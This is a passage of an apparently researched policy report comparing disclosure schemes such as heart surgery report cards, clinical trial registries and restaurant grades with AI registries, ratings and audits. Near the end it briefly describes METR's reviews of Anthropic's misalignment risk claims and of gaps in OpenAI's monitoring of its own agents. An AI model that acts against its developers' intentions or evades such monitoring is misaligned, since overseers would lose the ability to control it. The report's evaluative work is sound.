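The table shows the estimated effect of the report cards, in percentage points, on patients in the year after a heart attack. Sicker patients are those who had been in hospital during the year before the heart attack. The ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's report cards took effect.

| Outcome within a year | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
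|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Return to hospital with another heart attack | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Death | +0.1 to +0.4 | +0.4 to +0.8 |

Surgeons performed more bypass operations, but only on healthier patients, who gained little. Sicker patients did clearly worse. Their rate of heart failure rose by 2.1 percentage points, against an average of about 9.4% among all heart attack patients. The estimates for deaths are less certain, and only the highest one for sicker patients is statistically significant.

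When Dranove and colleagues applied the same method only to patients who had bypass surgery, they found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. The report cards therefore looked like a success if one counted only the patients surgeons had chosen to operate on.

The table doesn't show sicker patients getting fewer bypass operations, so refusals to operate can't fully explain the harm. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious with sicker patients generally. Angioplasty, in which a doctor widens an artery with a small balloon, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points among these patients, and treatment became slower. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, although other surveys found little effect on doctors' decisions.

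The report cards also did some good. Sicker heart attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough indicator of quality. They cautioned that they had measured only the first few years, before poor surgeons had time to leave the field or hospitals had time to invest in better care. When they compared the two states only with nearby Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the harm to sicker patients remained, but the rise in hospital spending was no longer statistically clear.

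They recommended testing report cards that cover everyone with an illness rather than only those who have a particular operation. A hospital could not improve such a mark by declining to operate on a heart attack patient, because the patient would count either way.

### Nursing homes and schools

In 2002 the US government began publishing quality measures for nursing homes that care for people after a hospital stay. *Do consumers respond to publicly reported quality information?* (2012) used data from 2000 to 2003 and found that patients became only slightly more likely to choose homes with better scores.

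The government later combined 12 measures into a rating of one to five stars. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016) found in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* that one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share, while five-star homes gained more than 6%. A one-star home with a tenth of its local market would drop to 9.2%, and a five-star home of the same size would rise to about 10.6%. These shifts are modest, but larger than those the original report cards produced. As with Yelp's hygiene alerts, a mark that was easier to understand drew a stronger response. Neither nursing home study shows that care improved in the homes that lost residents.

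Florida gave its schools letter grades, and parents could act on a grade by moving house. *What's in a Grade?* (Figlio and Lucas, 2004) used repeated sales of the same homes and found that the grades affected house prices and where families lived, even after accounting for test scores. An early version (Figlio and Lucas, 2000), which covered one school district, found that even arbitrary distinctions between grades had large effects on prices. The effect shrank with more years of data, a decline Figlio and Lucas attribute to the large part that chance played in the grades.

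Buyers would have good reason to learn this. Suppose that schools' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that luck adds a standard deviation of 10 to each year's score. The share of the variation that reflects true quality is then:

5² / (5² + 10²) = 25 / 125 = 20%

The best estimate for a school that scores 10 points above average is that it is only 2 points better than average. If a family would pay $1,000 for each point of quality, it might pay $10,000 extra when grades are new and $2,000 once it knows how unreliable they are.

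A study of a scheme's first year can therefore overstate its lasting effect. Most of the restaurant studies cover only the first few years after a change, and diners may since have become less attentive to grades as erratic as New York's.

### A trial registry with almost no penalties

Drug companies and universities have often left the results of disappointing clinical trials unpublished, so doctors see a treatment's successes more often than its failures. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the main data. After long disputes over which trials were covered, the government clarified the rules, and the first results under them were due in January 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each missing result.

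Anyone can download the ClinicalTrials.gov registry and work out which sponsors are late to report results. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (*The Lancet*, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre did this for every trial they could identify as due. Of 4,209 trials due by September 2019, sponsors had reported 1,722 (40.9%) on time and 2,686 (63.8%) in total. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018, although the researchers ran a public website that ranked sponsors by compliance.

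Large, experienced sponsors did much better than small ones, and companies did better than universities. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% on time.

The legal deadline had some effect, because sponsors submitted many more results as it approached. Half of the trials had reported within 424 days, 59 days after the deadline. A study from before the new rules found that 13.4% of trials reported within a year, but it included many that the law did not cover, so the true improvement is probably smaller than the rise from 13.4% to 40.9% suggests.

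Reporting has improved since 2019. According to an FDA announcement (2026), 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law have no results on the site. According to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), the share in a widely used independent tracker is 21.5%, compared with 36.2% in DeVito and colleagues' data. Part of that improvement would be expected even if sponsors' habits had not changed, because in 2019 no trial under the new rules was more than 20 months overdue, whereas some sponsors have now had more than eight years to submit late results.

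The FDA has hardly used its power to punish, and according to TranspariMED it had never fined anyone by November 2026. Fines of $10,000 a day for each of the 1,523 trials unreported in September 2019 would have totaled more than $15 million a day. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list names eight sponsors or researchers that received a formal notice of noncompliance. Six of the eight entries include a response letter, dated between about three and ten months after the notice, so writing to sponsors or researchers individually may get an answer even without a fine.

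Enforcement is slow because FDA staff have to check each trial's files to see if the law covers it. The agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings after a petition by Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, but refused to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

On 30 March 2026, the FDA tried the cheaper step of sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. TranspariMED, which had campaigned for this approach, expects sponsors to publish hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten of New York University, who led the petition, worried that the effort might be more symbolic than substantive. The FDA seems to have written to everyone who appeared to be late, so there is no comparison group. It could have measured the effect of the reminders by writing to a random half first and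 to the rest six months later.

Pressure from outsiders has achieved little so far. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign aimed at 39 sponsors with many missing results. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, though it fell at some sponsors. UAEM gives no figures for sponsors it did not contact, so the rise could have happened without the campaign.

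Browser makers can stop a CA's sales, but patients and doctors have no similar power over sponsors that withhold results, and the FDA has chosen not to use the power it has.

### Suspensions without an explanation

A company that wants to show customers it follows a standard, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, hires a certification body to check it. An accreditor checks the certification body. The US accreditor ANAB publishes a list of the management-system certification bodies it has suspended, with the standard, dates and a reason for each suspension.

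The list has eight suspensions, from March 2022 to October 2025. ANAB lifted three of them after 11 to 12 weeks, and the other five ended with the accreditation being withdrawn. The listed reason is "Voluntary" for six, "Financial" for one and "Conflicts in Ukraine" for one. None of the entries mentions poor auditing.

A certification body might ask for a "voluntary" suspension because it has lost interest in a standard or because it expects ANAB to act against it. eMudhra also called its exit voluntary, but anyone could read the incident reports and judge for themselves. OSHA's press releases likewise described each violation and its penalty.

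ANAB also lists three withdrawn applications for accreditation, all marked "Voluntary". One came from DNV Business Assurance USA, which applied in February 2024 to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, and withdrew that November. It may have had an ordinary business reason, but a customer can't tell from the entry.

The lists provide no evidence that publishing a suspension changes what certification bodies do, because they don't record how clients reacted or how the bodies' later audits turned out. With only eight suspensions in under four years, most of them unexplained, a study could also detect only a very large effect.

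### The schemes compared

The table below rates evidence as strong if chance, or something close to it, decided which firms or places got the mark and when. Moderate evidence has a reasonable comparison group. Weak evidence has none, or another cause explains the change about as well as the mark does.

| Scheme | What was shown | Who could act on it | What changed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
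| CT logs | Every logged certificate | Site owners, researchers, browser makers | Share of new certificates with errors fell from 12.4% to 0.02% in five years | Weak: rules and automation changed too |
| Browser distrust | Rejection of a CA's certificates | Browser makers | Symantec, Entrust and eMudhra left the business | Clear for the punished CAs, weak for the others |
| Los Angeles grade cards | A, B or C at the door | Diners, county | Sales rose 5.7% with an A; scores rose; illness fell as much in neighbouring counties without new cards | Strong for sales, weak for scores and illness |
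| Seattle and King County trial | Restaurant grades | Diners | No detectable fall in illness | Strong against a 20% fall |
| New York letter grades | A, B or C at the door | Diners, city | Final violation points fell about 17%; salmonella fell relative to the rest of the state | Weak for violations, moderate for salmonella |
| San Francisco scores on Yelp | Scores, then warnings about the worst | Diners | Fewer calls and direction searches; fewer repeat poor scores | Moderate |
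| Louisville scores on Yelp | Scores already on the city's website | Diners | Independent restaurants lost 12% to 14% fewer points | Moderate |
| Maricopa voluntary grades | Grade, if the restaurant agreed | Diners | Only 58% of inspections led to a grade; no clear change in hygiene | Weak |
| UK hygiene ratings | Rating from 0 to 5 | Diners | Over 90% display where compulsory, about 70% where voluntary | Moderate for display; illness apparently unstudied |
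| OSHA press releases | Named violators and their penalties | Workers, unions | Violations at nearby firms fell 73% | Strong for violations, weaker for injuries |
| Heart surgery report cards | Death rates by hospital and surgeon | Patients, referring doctors | More surgery on healthier patients; sicker patients did worse | Moderate, short-term only |
| Nursing home ratings | Separate measures, then stars | Patients, families | Small response at first; one-star homes later lost 8% of market share | Moderate |
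| Florida school grades | Letter grades | Home buyers | House prices moved, then the effect shrank | Moderate |
| Clinical trial registry | Missing and late results | FDA, campaigners | 40.9% on time in 2019; missing results since down to 21.5% to 29.6% | Weak |
| ANAB suspensions | Dates and a short reason | Certification bodies' clients | Not recorded | None |

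## What AI registries and public ratings exist, and have they changed anything?

As of the end of 2026, several governments run or are building public registries of AI systems or their developers. An entry usually shows that someone has filed the required information. None of the registries in the table has a grade that an independent assessor could lower. Universities and campaign groups publish grades for AI developers, but no buyer or regulator has to act on them.

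| Registry | What it lists | What the public can see | Can it show a downgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | AI systems for high-risk uses | Provider, purpose, status, any outside certificate | Yes, if the provider marks a system as withdrawn or recalled |
| New York State list | The largest AI developers | Which developers have filed | Only if a name disappears |
| China's filing lists | Algorithms and generative AI services | Name, provider, purpose, filing number | Officials can cancel a filing, but there is no lower grade |
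| Germany's MaKI | AI systems in public administration | Purpose, responsible body, risk class | It shows systems leaving use, but not whether they did badly |

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk uses of AI. The examples in *AI Act*, the European Commission's online guide to the law, include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers must enter such systems in an EU database before selling them, and public authorities that use one must register that use. Under Annex VIII of the Act, the provider gives its name, the system's purpose, a short description of how it works, any certificate from an outside assessor, and whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled.

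A recall would be a visible downgrade. But the provider makes the entry and, for most high-risk uses, also carries out the assessment. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, so most entries will rely on the provider's own claims. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) points out that systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section that the public can't see.

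A provider may decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow clerical task, but it must still register the system. The European Commission had proposed ending this duty, according to the law firm Cooley, but legislators kept it and reduced the information that providers must enter. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describe these entries as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". A provider must write down its reasons for claiming the exemption, and national authorities can ask to see them. A journalist could use the database to find every recruitment tool whose provider claims the exemption, but would need an authority's help to check whether the claims were sound.

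The database has not had time to change anything. It was not yet available when Peljto and colleagues carried out their study. The European Parliament approved amendments that postponed parts of the Act because the necessary standards were late, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The main duties for the listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

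### New York's registration portal

New York State's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

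Under the law published in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer files a statement with its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if its ownership or other important details change. A new state office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Because filing requires only identifying information and paperwork, the list can include developers with poor safeguards.

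No large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, so a name missing from the list could mean a violation. But the list doesn't have to include the reason. The developer might have let its statement lapse, or its revenue might have dropped below the threshold. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

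Large developers must also publish a safety framework, which describes how they manage the most serious risks. If a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A framework therefore works somewhat like a CA's practice statement, which a third party used to catch HARICA's mistake.

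Outsiders will have much less information to compare with an AI developer's framework. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model that leads to someone's death. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Large developers must also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which are confidential too. From 2028, the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised totals.

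Some of this secrecy makes sense, because an incident report may describe a weakness that others could exploit, and a developer may be franker with an office that keeps its answers private. But a customer who reads that the office reviewed six incidents won't know whose models were involved. A company's incidents can therefore hurt its reputation only if the attorney general brings a case or someone leaks the report. By contrast, any Entrust customer could have read about the company's failures on Bugzilla years before Chrome acted.

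New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state's reporting is confidential, but it still puts New York ahead of many governments. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting and sharing AI incidents.

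Illinois may produce more useful material for a registry than New York. Chip Dispatch reports that an Illinois law will require independent audits of developers' safety compliance from the start of 2027, so outsiders would check the kind of claims that developers in New York make about themselves.

### China's filing lists

Since March 2022, China has required companies to file details of some recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The rule covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public. In 2023, China extended the requirement to generative AI services such as chatbots, whose providers must also carry out a security assessment. The regulator had listed 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

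China's algorithm registry gives officials far more information than it gives the public. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes companies submitting information about training data and an assessment of their own security risks. The public list gives little beyond each service's name, company, purpose and filing number.

Companies must display their filing number in their app or on their website, much as a restaurant displays its grade card, and officials can cancel a filing that a company obtained by hiding facts. The effect of publishing the lists is hard to isolate because a provider needs a filing before it can offer a chatbot to the public. A company that changes its chatbot to get through the process is responding to the regulator's power to keep it off the market, and would probably do the same if the list were secret. No published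 study appears to have separated the effect of publication from that of the filing requirement.

### Government registries of algorithms

Some registries cover the software that public bodies use themselves. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registries in September 2020, and by 2024 one survey had found 69 active registries worldwide. Peljto and colleagues examined the two main German examples.

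Researchers turned the requirements in a detailed 2025 proposal for a national German registry into checklists, then marked each item as present, absent, partly present or impossible for an outsider to check. The government's registry, MaKI, opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use. By May 2026 it listed 115 systems in use and 205 that were being planned or phased out, so only 36% of the listed systems were running.

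Entry in MaKI is voluntary. The registry has fields for a data-protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data, but these fields were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. MaKI shows a risk class for each system but not the reasoning behind it. The other German platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, is mainly for research and industry. It lists 1,305 projects and publishes nothing about their risks. Neither platform gives the public a proper way to report a problem with an entry.

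An empty assessment field is as ambiguous as a missing hygiene sticker in an English café. The agency may not have needed an assessment, may have skipped a compulsory one, or may have done one and kept it private. Voluntary registries can also leave out the systems people would most want to know about. Peljto and colleagues cite research showing that Amsterdam and Helsinki listed mostly uncontroversial systems and excluded areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

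The best evidence on how registries affect behaviour comes from the Netherlands, which opened a national registry in December 2022. Peljto and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who called the registries a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". She found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Watchdogs told her the information was of limited use to them. But registering a system made civil servants think about whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks.

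That is a real change in behaviour, but no downgrade caused it. Filling in the form improved civil servants' thinking, and would have done so even if no citizen had read the entry.

### Assessments that could supply a grade

These registries lack a measure of how closely outsiders have looked, and the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues could add one. The table applies the levels to a hypothetical developer's claims that its chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks and that its staff monitor the stronger models it uses internally.

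| Level | Possible now? | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Yes, it matches the best current practice | Prompts that get the chatbot to help with an attack | That nobody monitors the internal models |
| AAL-2 | Yes, as a near-term goal | Gaps in the internal monitoring, from records and staff interviews | Records that managers have forged |
| AAL-3 | Not yet | Some false statements that an AAL-2 audit would take on trust | A very careful deception |
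| AAL-4 | Not yet | Any deception large enough to matter | A danger that nobody yet knows how to test for |

At AAL-1, auditors can mainly judge one system, while at AAL-2 they see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every developer whose models are within about a year of the state of the art, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. A registry that opened today could therefore show two levels at most, and a company determined to deceive its auditors might qualify for either.

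An AAL rates the evidence, not the developer's safeguards. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a prototype that does judge quality. Assessors interview everyone involved with a system, from its leaders and designers to its users and the people it affects. They then check each stage of its life, from the original idea to monitoring after launch, against a list of best practices. The weakest stage sets the overall rating, so if a housing agency designed and tested its software well but never monitored it after launch, the software would be rated poorly.

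This rule stops a developer from hiding one serious weakness behind several strengths, as an average would allow. But it also magnifies assessors' mistakes. Suppose that a system has eight stages, all of them sound, and that an assessor wrongly marks down a sound stage 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight stages get the right mark is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

With a 10% error rate, the system would get too low a rating 57% of the time. Restaurant inspectors who looked at identical conditions disagreed nearly 60% of the time, so 10% may be optimistic for something as complicated as an AI system.

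The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems, a tool that labels business documents at a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts, and concluded that the method was usable and could uncover problems specific to each system. These early tests don't show whether two teams would give the same system the same rating, or whether a higher rating means fewer people come to harm. The researchers call for larger and longer studies.

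### Do AI developers respond to published scores?

The longest series of public scores for AI developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They ask 100 questions about what a developer discloses, such as where its training data came from and how much computing power it used, and award a point for each satisfactory answer. The table combines the first round, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), with the follow-ups of 2024 and 2025.

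| Round | Developers | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | 14 |

The jump in 2024 was partly a success for public scoring. In the first round, the researchers searched for information that was already public. In the second, they asked developers to submit answers, and the average developer disclosed something new on 16.6 of the 100 questions. Without those new disclosures, the average score would have been about 41, only slightly above the first round. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking developers directly, with a published score at stake.

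*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score had dropped to 40. Some of the fall came from tougher questions and from new entrants such as xAI, which scored 14. The nine companies that took part in both of the last two rounds fell only from about 55 to 49 on average, but some individual scores changed much more. IBM rose from 64 to 95, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18.

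Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers in the middle of the ranking avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for the top. The scores are consistent with this, although there is no unscored group of developers to compare them with. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments may care about transparency. Whatever the reason for Meta's lower score, the index has no gatekeeper who could penalize the company for it.

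The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies from A to F. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

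Four of the seven companies that the institute had also graded in July 2025 did better in December. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gained a third of a grade, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek moved from an F to a D. The companies may have become safer, but five months is a short time to change how a company works. The graders also use companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company can give them more evidence without changing its practices. Researchers could compare restaurants' scores with reported illnesses, but there is no such independent count of harm for AI developers.

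### New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses AI software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the selection rates are 40% and 24%, and the women's impact ratio is:

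24% / 40% = 0.6

A ratio of 1 means the software selected both groups equally often. The law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software. The law depends on publicity and the threat of discrimination lawsuits to make the employer act.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 (5%) and the required notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

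The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software that replaces a human decision or substantially assists it. Each employer decides whether its own software does that, so one that expects an embarrassing ratio can conclude that the law doesn't apply. An applicant who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has a lawful exemption or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

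The city's enforcement has been weak as well. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit by the Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), found that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one that was breaking the rules. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. Few applicants would know that software had rejected them, so few would have reason to complain.

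Neither investigation measured whether hiring became fairer. They show that a legal duty to publish an audit produces few audits when the rated party decides whether the duty applies and the regulator rarely checks. The clinical trial registry also had disputes over coverage and a lack of fines, but its sponsors reported far more often, perhaps because the public could see which trials existed and so which results were missing.

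### Two published reviews and a government order in 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published two critical assessments of leading developers in October 2026. The first, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

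In this review, METR agreed with the conclusion but criticised the evidence for it, and a single grade would blur those two judgements. METR also drew on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the published documents would probably have been too generous. It is too early to tell whether the criticism has changed anything at Anthropic.

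In the same month, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. This case comes closest of all the AI cases to a published criticism followed by an improvement. But OpenAI had agreed to METR's investigation, so it may have acted on what the investigators told it rather than on the publicity. Both of METR's assessments were public marks in the loose sense that anyone could see how a developer had measured up, but neither changed the developer's status on any list, and nobody had to stop buying from it.

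In the third event, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored 19 days later, on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). No AI index or registry has had an effect nearly as fast or as large, but Anthropic was obeying a government order, so the case is evidence of a gatekeeper's power rather than the effect of publicity.

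The order also differed from Chrome's distrust of Entrust. Chrome published its reasons and gave months of notice, so other CAs could see what to avoid and website owners could prepare. The US arrangement for testing new models is officially voluntary, and an executive order of June 2026 disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the arrangement, according to The Information. Other developers therefore know that the government can take a model off the market, but they know much less about how to avoid the same treatment.

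## Which design features would carry over to a registry of AI assurance?

A registry of AI assurance could copy several features of Certificate Transparency (CT) and restaurant grades. The evidence for some of these features is good, while others rest on little more than a plausible argument. AI also differs from both industries. It has few leading developers, they change their products often, much of the evidence about the products' safety is confidential, and outsiders can rarely count the harm the products cause.

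### A gatekeeper that acts on the status

The most important feature for a registry to copy is probably the power to shut a firm out of a market. Browser makers used that power to put Symantec and Entrust out of the certificate business, while the FDA has fined nobody for missing trial results, and many are still missing. But AI has no equivalent of a browser. Chrome checks a website's certificate on every visit, whereas people reach an AI model through the developer's own app, through another company's product or by downloading it. No company controls all of these routes, so a registry would have to rely on several gatekeepers that each control only some of them.

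Public buyers are the most practical candidates, because one already works in a similar way. FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. According to its *Significant Change Notifications* (2026), it may require a provider under a formal corrective action plan to delay significant changes or seek approval in advance. The provider keeps its customers but loses some freedom to change its product. Brundage and colleagues want the strictest audit requirements for AI that governments buy for health and defence. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) adds that such demand has to come first, because certifiers will not invest in assessing AI until they expect enough customers.

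Some developers sell nothing to governments, and agencies may be slow to leave those that do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites an estimate that switching to another model costs 19% to 34% of what a firm spent on building its AI agents and workflows. A website owner, by contrast, can get a new certificate free from Let's Encrypt. A downgrade will therefore affect new contracts more than existing ones.

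Cloud marketplaces, which offer models from many developers, are the closest equivalent to browsers, and they could refuse to list a model whose assessment had lapsed. Hosts can remove models, as the platform Together AI did when it took DeepSeek-V3.1 off one of its services in May 2026 (Facchini 2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*), though nothing suggests this was a punishment. But Google and Microsoft develop models as well as running clouds, so they would be judging their rivals. Google has the same conflict with Chrome, because it also runs a certificate authority (CA), and outsiders can look for favouritism only because Chrome's team publishes the reasons for its decisions.

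Insurers could use a registry of AI assurance to set premiums. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) point out in *AI Governance through Markets* that cyber insurers lower premiums for firms with good security and may turn away those with poor security. When premiums for commercial property rose, some owners fitted new roofs. An insurer could likewise charge a business more if the registry had lowered the status of the AI model the business relied on.

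However, insurers find AI hard to price. The systems are opaque, and thousands of businesses may depend on the same model, so one fault could bring claims from all of them at once. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are moving to exclude AI harms from their policies. An insurer that excludes these harms has no reason to consult a registry.

Governments have the most power, as the US order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. New York already forbids large developers from operating a frontier model without a current registration, and it could also require a current assessment. A government that does this would need to publish its reasons, as Chrome does, so that other developers know what to avoid.

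The small number of developers weakens all of these gatekeepers. When Chrome dropped Entrust, website owners could buy nearly the same product from many other CAs. If buyers shut out one of the three leading AI developers, they would lose a product with few close substitutes and leave the other two with more power. Developers know this, so they are unlikely to believe a threat of complete exclusion. Gatekeepers need smaller penalties that they would be willing to use.

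### A tamper-evident record kept apart from the judgement

CT logs record certificates, and each root program decides separately what to do about them. An AI registry could divide the work in the same way, with a public, append-only log holding every assessment, change of status and incident notice, and buyers, insurers and regulators each deciding how to respond. Saparning proposes publishing revocations in such logs so that all of them see the same status. The log would also keep earlier grades, whereas Los Angeles County's website removed a restaurant's C after a paid re-inspection.

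Confidentiality makes public logging harder for AI. A CT log holds the whole certificate, but an audit report may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board and some regulators get the full report and the public gets a summary. The log could hold the summary and a hash of the full report. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the contents, but it would stop anyone from quietly replacing the report later. A court that obtained a copy of the report could check it against the logged hash.

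A log also can't reveal what nobody put into it, because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, an unlogged action leaves no gap in the record. CT partly solves this because browsers reject unlogged certificates, but an AI model works equally well without being logged. Until some gatekeeper refuses unlogged models, a registry could show that its records are intact but not that they are complete.

### Tying a status to an exact version

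A registry entry is useful only if people can tell which system it describes. For models that people download, signing already makes this possible. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has a tool for AI models, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes:

1. The tool hashes every file that makes up the model and lists the hashes in a document called a manifest.
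2. The developer signs the manifest after proving its identity by logging in to an account.
3. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature.
4. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again and compare them with the signed manifest.

In Red Hat's example, deleting one configuration file from a small IBM model made the check fail. A registry could include the manifest's hash in its entry so that customers could confirm their files are the ones the assessor examined.

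The signature proves who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe, that the assessor was competent or that the developer described the training honestly. Who can check the contents of an entry varies, according to Transparency.dev. Only a domain's owner can say whether a website certificate was authorised, but for one type of security device, anyone can rebuild the software from its published source code and see if the result matches the log. Nobody outside a leading AI developer could rebuild its model, because training is too expensive and involves randomness.

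Signing also doesn't help much with models that people use over the internet, because customers never hold the files. Facchini gives two examples from 2026. On 1 July, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter but the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A signature covering only the weights would not have changed. From 8 October, Google sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash instead. Customers could still use the old name, and Google announced the change in its changelog but not in the model's replies.

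A manifest for an online service would have to cover the weights, filters, default settings and the hidden instructions that steer the model. Facchini recommends that every reply carry a record of the version that produced it, but the customer would still have to trust the developer to record it truthfully.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a stronger method that uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that can prove which software they are running. After an audit, the enclaves would produce a certificate of the whole system for a public registry. A user could ask for a certificate with each reply, which would match the registered one only if the system had not changed. The method needs a lot of extra computing, and developers may change their systems faster than auditors can check them. At present it could cover only a few critical uses.

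### Live certification and expiry by default

Shorter certificate lifetimes protect people whose software never checks for revocation, and the same reasoning applies to AI assessments. An assessment with no end date stays in circulation until someone withdraws it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts most AI governance documents, which have no stated end, with DO-330, an aviation standard for the tools engineers use to build and check aircraft software. Under DO-330, a relevant change to a tool cancels its approval unless the applicant shows that the approval still holds, so the approval can lapse before anyone notices a problem.

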